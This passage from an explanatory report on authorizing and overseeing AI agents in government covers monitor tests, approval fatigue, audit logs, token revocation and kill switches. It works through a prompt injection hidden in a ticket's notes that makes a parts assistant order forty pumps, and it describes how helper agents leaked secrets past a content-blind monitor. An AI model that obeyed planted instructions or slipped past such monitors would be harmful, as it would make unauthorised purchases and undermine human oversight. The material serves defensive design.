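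All nine leaks happened in code review, where the monitor stopped none of the attacks. The helper's job there was to post comments that outsiders could read, so it could put the secret in a permitted comment. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for any monitor that ignores content. Such a monitor has to treat a harmless comment and a leak alike, because both have the same holder, operation and destination.

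A further test, with scripted agents instead of a model, compared DelegateGuard with simpler defences.

| Defence | Attacked runs that leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 100% |
| Fixed list of allowed destinations | 20% | 100% |
| Rules on which data may go where | 20% | 100% |
| Filter that blocks any output containing the secret | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

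By this measure, a fixed list did as well as DelegateGuard. In ten other cases, a helper either sent the wrong data to an allowed destination or acted after someone had cancelled the task. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, and the fixed list blocked none.

The system also depends heavily on the first grant. When the researchers added one outside address to it, as a careless administrator might for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks in their basic test succeeded. When they left out permission to send data, the monitor blocked every harmless task. The templates covered five workflows that the researchers designed themselves. An agency whose staff ask for unexpected things would have to write many more templates or broaden its grants.

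The models were also much weaker than those an agency would probably use. In a single-step test, Qwen2.5-7B attempted the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases, and an even smaller Llama model in 44. This tests the monitor on many bad requests, but it overstates how much protection the monitor would add to a model that seldom makes them.

The published results don't show which of the three systems is best. MiniScope's evaluation has no attack success rate, Progent's main results come from AgentDojo, and DelegateGuard's come from its authors' own workflows. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* says that the field lacks agreed criteria, and that tests should also measure wrongly refused calls, the burden on users, delay, and how well a system works with existing identity systems.

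### The order hidden in the ticket

Suppose the notes on ticket 4471 contain an instruction for the assistant to order forty pumps, and the supervisor in unit A is using the assistant. Whether the order goes through depends on what the supervisor has asked for.

| Supervisor's request | Access granted for the task | Planted order for unit C | Planted order for unit A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise ticket 4471 | Read tickets in A | Refused | Refused |
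| Order one pump for ticket 4471 | Read tickets in A; create one purchase request in A for one pump | Refused | Refused |
| Order what this week's tickets call for | Read tickets in A; create purchase requests in A | Refused | Accepted |

The summary needs no permission to order. For the single pump, the supervisor has already supplied the values, so ordinary code can check them.

The third request is different because the supervisor lets whoever writes the tickets decide what to order. A role for ordering parts would include the necessary permission. MiniScope's solver would include it too, because the plan needs it. DelegateGuard would check the operation and the destination, and both would be right. Progent would require approval for an order of forty pumps, but also for the genuine orders.

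The organisation can still limit the harm if mechanics enter the parts they need in a separate ticket field that nobody else can edit. Ordinary code can then reject any order that doesn't match that field, without reading the notes. It can also cap the quantity per ticket and the total cost per week. These caps would stop someone who took over a mechanic's account from ordering forty pumps, though that person could still order four.

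If the parts field is reliable, though, the organisation hardly needs a language model to place these orders, because a conventional program could read the field and create the purchase requests. The model is most useful when a mechanic has written "may also need a gasket, check with B" in the notes, but then no fixed rule can tell a real need from a planted one. The remaining safeguard is for a person to review the order before it goes out.

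### Can people approve the risky calls?

People are poor at approving many small actions in a row. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was designed to ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some users turn the questions off entirely.

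Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic's testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) in a test described by the software blog Hyrax. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

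An automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same dangerous commands (89%), missed the other 116, and did not get worse over time. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most of the prompts with that classifier, so an independent test would be valuable. The catch rate also doesn't measure how many safe commands the classifier would block. The classifier would be hard to justify as the only check on government purchases.

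The same data suggests that people's attention is better spent reviewing plans than individual prompts. Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of individual prompts. The two rates don't measure the same thing, since users may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it is dangerous. But the difference is consistent with users reading plans more carefully than prompts.

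For the parts assistant, this favours having the supervisor approve a list of orders rather than individual tool calls. If each permission used in the hypothetical week of 100 requests required one call, asking about every call would produce 150 prompts, nearly all for harmless lookups. Asking only about orders would produce 10, and the supervisor could review each day's orders together at the end of the day. An order for forty pumps would stand out in a list where every other quantity was one or two.

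Ordinary code should build that list from the purchase requests, because a misled model could describe forty pumps as one. The list should show the part, quantity, cost and ticket, and whether the part appears in the ticket's parts field or only in its notes. The ordering system should also hold each request until the supervisor approves it. If the assistant controlled the hold, an injected instruction might release the order.

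Phogat of Customs and Border Protection and Rojas of the Department of Agriculture disagreed in October, partly over how much human oversight agencies can sustain. Phogat wants a person always in the loop, and clear policies and workflow definitions before an agency goes ahead with AI. Rojas doubts that agencies can keep a person involved at every step, and would let the tools do the work and report back to staff, with restricted privileges and continuous monitoring as safeguards, MeriTalk reports.

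Anthropic's figures support Rojas if "in the loop" means approving every step. By the end of a long session, people stop about one dangerous command in twenty, so their approval would give little protection even at an agency with enough staff. But a report after the fact is too late for some actions. If the assistant orders forty pumps on Monday and the supervisor reads about it on Friday, the supplier may already have shipped them.

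Phogat's position is stronger if it means that a person must approve actions that spend money or are hard to undo. The parts assistant could then look up stock without approval, since at worst a misled assistant would show the supervisor something the supervisor is already allowed to see, but its purchase requests would wait for approval. The agency would still need enough supervisors to read those requests properly, and 1,000 questions a day with the same mix of requests would produce 100 orders a day. If that is too many, the agency could automatically approve small orders that match the parts field and have people review the rest.

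## Can an agent's actions be traced, its rights reviewed and its credentials withdrawn?

The limits on the parts assistant are unproven until someone shows that the receiving systems enforce them. Before signing an authorization to operate, an official can ask the owner for evidence, including an inventory of agents and their owners, a list of each agent's effective permissions, tests in which the receiving systems refuse forbidden calls, and logs that tie each action to both an agent and a user.

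### Inventory and effective permissions

The inventory entry for the parts assistant should list its identifier, its sponsor, its model and tools, the systems it can call and the date its approval expires. The Five Eyes guidance recommends a trusted registry of all active agents. The risks it covers include the "orphaned agent", which, as Enterprise Security Tech explains, has broad permissions but no clear owner.

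An inventory compiled by asking owners will miss those agents, so the official should also ask for a comparison with the receiving systems' logs. Somebody has to explain any identifier that called the ticket system last month but isn't in the inventory. Few agencies can say on demand what their agents can reach, according to MeriTalk. That is plausible, given that the audit of Customs and Border Protection found that its access management system did not cover all its applications.

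An agent's effective permissions are everything it can do, counting every source of access. The service account's own entry might list three permissions while a group the account belongs to adds six more. The owner should therefore compile the list from the ticket, inventory and ordering systems themselves. With delegated tokens, the owner should keep a separate list for each kind of user: two permissions when the assistant works for a clerk, three for a supervisor, and three for the nightly stock check.

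### Testing refusals

There are only nine permissions, so the owner can test every combination of user and permission. Clerks and supervisors in three units make six kinds of user, which gives 54 combinations. The receiving systems should accept 15 of these and refuse 39. The nightly check adds nine more, of which the systems should accept three. A short program can send all 63 calls without involving the model.

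The 18 permitted calls matter because a switched-off ordering system would also pass the other 45 tests, in which the call should be refused. The refusals have to come from the receiving system, or from the gateway in front of an older one. If the assistant's own code blocks a call first, the test does not show what a thief could do with the credential elsewhere.

A second group of tests uses credentials that are wrong in some way.

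| Test call | What a refusal shows |
|---|---|
| A token for the ticket system, sent to the inventory system | The inventory system checks the intended recipient |
| A token one minute past its expiry time | The system checks expiry |
| A token in which the tester has changed "unit A" to "unit C" | The system checks the signature |
| A copied token, sent without the assistant's private key | The token works only with that key |
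| An unexpired token, sent after the owner has disabled the assistant | Withdrawal takes effect before the token expires |

A round of tests covers only the configuration tested. MeriTalk reports that Alex Hornberger, a technical director at the Defense Information Systems Agency, wants continuous security testing because scheduled exercises risk becoming compliance drills that give only a snapshot. The owner could run the 63 calls every night and after every change to the tools or permissions. A successful test of a purchase request on the live system orders a part, but a dummy part number would avoid this.

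### A log record that names the agent and the user

Suppose the instruction in ticket 4471 now asks for forty pumps for unit A, and it succeeds while the supervisor is asking for a summary, because the token also allowed orders. The ordering system could record:

```
{
  "time": "2026-11-16T14:02:11Z",
  "recorded_by": "ordering-system",
  "user": "supervisor-unit-a",
  "agent": "parts-assistant",
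  "agent_run": "run-8841",
  "template": "parts-assistant-v12",
  "action": "create-purchase-request",
  "details": { "unit": "A", "part": "pump", "quantity": 40 },
  "decision": "allowed",
  "rule": "orders-v7",
  "token_id": "t-59c2",
  "request_id": "q-20417"
}
```

| Investigator's question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What made the call? | The parts assistant, in run 8841 |
| On whose authority? | The supervisor in unit A |
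| What did it do? | Requested forty pumps for unit A |
| Why did the ordering system accept it? | Version 7 of the ordering rules allowed it |
| How was the assistant configured? | As in version 12 of its template |
| What else happened with the same token? | Search the logs for t-59c2 |
| Did the supervisor want the pumps? | Look up q-20417 in the assistant's own log |

The assistant's log would show that the supervisor typed "summarise ticket 4471" and that the application fetched the ticket's notes just before the order. This suggests that the notes caused the order but doesn't prove it.

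This record would omit the supervisor if the assistant used only a service account. If it used the supervisor's credentials instead, the record would omit the assistant, and the supervisor could be held responsible for forty pumps.

NIST's ten principles for agent identity call for a tamper-evident trail that the agent cannot alter, according to Biometric Update. The ordering system can meet this by sending its records to a separate store that the assistant has no permission to change. The assistant's own log is weaker evidence because an intruder who controlled the assistant's server could write false entries, and protecting the log afterwards would not correct them.

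### Reviewing agents that exist for minutes

Account reviews under AC-2 work when an account still exists at the next review. If the parts assistant started a new agent for each of 1,000 daily questions, and each agent ran for five minutes, an annual review would have to cover 365,000 agents, with only three or four running at a typical moment. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) states more generally that identity management assumes long-lived human accounts, while agents are short-lived, update themselves and may act for many users at once.

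Instead, a reviewer can examine the template used to create the agents. The *Agentic AI Reference Architecture* from Entrust, which sells identity products, recommends one template for each class of agent, listing its purpose, permissions, access conditions and owner. The parts assistant might need three templates, one each for stock questions, summaries and orders. The reviewer would ask whether each permission still serves the stated purpose and whether the owner still accepts responsibility. The token service's policy needs the same review because it determines what access an agent actually gets.

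This works only if every agent comes from an approved template. The token service can enforce that by refusing credentials to any other agent. Adding a tool would create a new template version that needs approval, so reviews would happen when a template changed as well as once a year. The reviewer should also compare a sample of runs with their templates. If an agent created to summarise a ticket tried to order a pump, the reviewer should investigate even if the ordering system refused the request.

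The Coalition for Secure AI would go further and tie each agent's short-lived identity to a signature of its current code and model, which the organisation would validate at every critical operation. This would close a gap in ordinary certificates, which remain valid when a developer replaces the model. It is harder when a supplier hosts the model, because the agency has to trust the supplier to report which version is running. It also would not detect the planted order, since the ticket changes neither the code nor the model.

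Templates help less on a platform such as GenAI.mil, where users have built hundreds of thousands of agents. If each agent has its own template, the reviewer has as many templates to review as agents. The platform could give every new agent a standard template with no access to other systems, and require a review only when someone requests more access.

### Why a token can outlive its account

An owner who suspects that something is wrong with the assistant can withdraw its access in several ways, which take effect at different times.

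| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the assistant at the token service | New tokens | Calls with tokens already issued |
| Disable its account at a receiving system | All calls there, if the system checks the account each time | Calls to other systems |
| Revoke its certificate | New connections, once systems learn of the revocation | Open connections, and tokens that work without the certificate |
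| Let its tokens expire | Each token at its own expiry time | Calls until then, and renewals |

A signed token can keep working after the assistant is disabled, because the ticket system may check it without contacting another system. The ticket system verifies the signature, recipient and expiry time from the token itself, which is fast and works even when the token service is down. But if the owner disables the assistant at 14:01 and a token expires at 14:05, the ticket system will accept that token for four more minutes. In the final version of its token guidance, NIST acknowledges that system-wide revocation isn't always possible for such tokens, according to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*.

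The ticket system could instead check every token it receives with the token service. Revocation would then take effect on the next call, but each call would require an extra lookup and the ticket system would depend on the token service. Alternatively, the token service could notify the receiving systems when it cancels a token, and they could reject it from then on.

The owner should first stop the token service from issuing new tokens. Otherwise, the assistant could replace a cancelled token by requesting another. The owner should then block the assistant at the three receiving systems and revoke its certificate. The owner should do the same for any helper agents, and somebody has to look for purchase requests already on their way to a supplier.

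The largest number of calls a thief can make with a stolen token is the call rate multiplied by the time remaining:

- 60-minute token: 2 calls a second × 3,600 seconds = 7,200 calls
- 5-minute token: 2 calls a second × 300 seconds = 600 calls

These figures assume the token is stolen as soon as it is issued. If theft is equally likely at any point in the token's life, the averages are 3,600 and 300 calls. A limit of ten calls a minute would also cap the 60-minute token at 600 calls. But the number of calls is only a rough guide to the harm. In the Drift breach, one query could return up to 10,000 support cases.

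If tokens last only five minutes, a two-hour job would need 24 of them instead of two 60-minute ones, and an outage at the token service would stop the job within five minutes. Renewal can be automatic. IETF's draft *Workload Identity* (2025) describes programs that obtain credentials through an interface on their own machine. The issuer can use this interface to supply replacements on request or send them unprompted. But an intruder who controls the assistant's server can use the same interface to get a new token every five minutes.

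### Binding a token to a key

Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which NIST recommends against token theft, works as follows:

1. The assistant creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. When the assistant requests a token, it proves that it holds the private key. The token service puts a fingerprint of the matching public key in the token.
3. For each call, the application signs a short statement containing the address it is calling, the type of request, the time and a unique number.
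4. The ticket system checks the statement against the key named in the token, and rejects it if it is old or if the system has seen its number before.

Someone who copies the token from a log can't produce the signed statement, so they can make none of the 7,200 calls otherwise possible. The protection fails if the private key is stored beside the token and the thief takes both. This protection might have done little for Drift's customers if the intruder could have copied the keys from the same cloud environment. Even if the key is in hardware, an intruder who controls the running server can use it to sign.

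Binding does nothing about the planted order, because the application signs that call with its own key like any other.

### NIST's guidance on tokens

On 15 September, NIST (2026) announced the final version of Interagency Report 8587, which it wrote with CISA. The report covers the signed tokens that systems use for single sign-on, for accepting another organisation's logins and for calls between programs.

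Tokens should last no more than an hour, and systems must reject any that have expired or do not name a recipient (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*). The five-minute token in the token exchange example meets these requirements, but so would a 60-minute one, so an agency could follow the guidance and still let a thief make 7,200 calls with a stolen token. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), the first draft of the report, let token lifetimes vary with whether a system could revoke tokens and detect stolen ones. On that reasoning, an owner who cannot revoke a token early should choose a lifetime closer to five minutes than to sixty.

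The report also bars agencies from logging tokens or any personal data inside them. The sample record does not break the rule on tokens, because it contains only the token's identifier. It could break the rule on personal data if the "user" field holds an employee's name or email address copied from the token. An account number that only the organisation can match to a person is safer, and it still lets an investigator trace the order.

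Limiting a token's lifetime does not protect against someone who has the issuer's signing key, who can forge tokens with any expiry time. NIST cites an attack in which foreign actors used a stolen commercial key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. The final report recommends using a signing key for at most 90 days on high-impact systems and less than a year on others. According to Biometric Update, the draft required dedicated hardware for signing on high-impact systems, while the final version accepts other ways of isolating the signing process.

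According to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026), cloud providers protect the signing keys and issue the tokens, while agencies manage access policies and review permissions. Both have to act to revoke access after a theft, so the parts assistant's owner should find out in advance whom to call at the provider and how quickly it can cancel a token.

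The guidance is voluntary unless a policy or agreement makes it binding, so an authorizing official who wants the one-hour limit should make it a condition of approval. The draft cites a statute that excludes national security systems, whose owners would have to adopt the limits some other way. The final report covers signed tokens that AI agents use but not the wider risks of agents' access. Mascellino reports that NIST and CISA are still developing guidelines on those risks.

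### Automatic shut-off

Under NIST's ten principles, an agent's access should be temporary and revocable, but the principles don't specify who should revoke it or how fast. If the parts assistant made two calls a second, it would make 1,200 calls in the ten minutes a security analyst might take to respond to an alert.

Nitin Pillai, chief technology officer of the security company Appgate, said on 2 December that organisations deploying agents lack a quick way to disable compromised ones, MeriTalk reports. Appgate is developing an automated kill switch that would detect when an agent departs from its normal behaviour and quarantine it. Duncan Greatwood of Xage Security argues in FedScoop that access should be "revocable at machine speed". Both companies sell security products, but the arithmetic supports the need for some automatic response.

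The main objection to letting a monitor shut down the assistant is false alarms. If the assistant handled 1,000 questions a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one in every 1,000, it would shut the assistant down by mistake about once a day. If a real attack came every 20 days, there would be about 20 mistaken shutdowns for each justified one. An attacker could also cause shutdowns by planting text that made the assistant behave oddly, even if the attack achieved nothing else.

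Shutting down the parts assistant by mistake is an inconvenience, because staff can look up stock in the inventory system themselves. Mistakenly shutting down an agent that defends a military network could be far worse, because the agent might stop halfway through changing a firewall or during an attack. Pillai accepts that people may need to oversee shutdowns of mission-critical systems. Chris Cardran, a federal security adviser at Splunk, which sells monitoring software, also wants a human in the loop where an automated response could disrupt a network.

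The choice is easier if the automatic response stops short of a full shutdown. After an unusual order, the system could suspend the assistant's permission to create purchase requests but leave its lookups running. Supervisors could still order parts directly, and a person would decide whether to restore the permission or disable the assistant. For a network-defence agent, the automatic step might block new changes but let the agent finish or reverse the current one. The agent's owner would have to define that safe stopping point before deployment and have staff ready to take over.

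The token service and receiving systems should carry out any response, because a misled model may not follow an instruction to stop. An official can ask for a drill in which the owner starts a harmless series of test calls, orders the assistant disabled, and reads the time of the last accepted call from the receiving systems' logs. If tokens last five minutes and are not revoked earlier, calls should stop within five minutes of the order. If they continue for an hour, some credential is missing from the owner's inventory or lasts longer than the owner thought.
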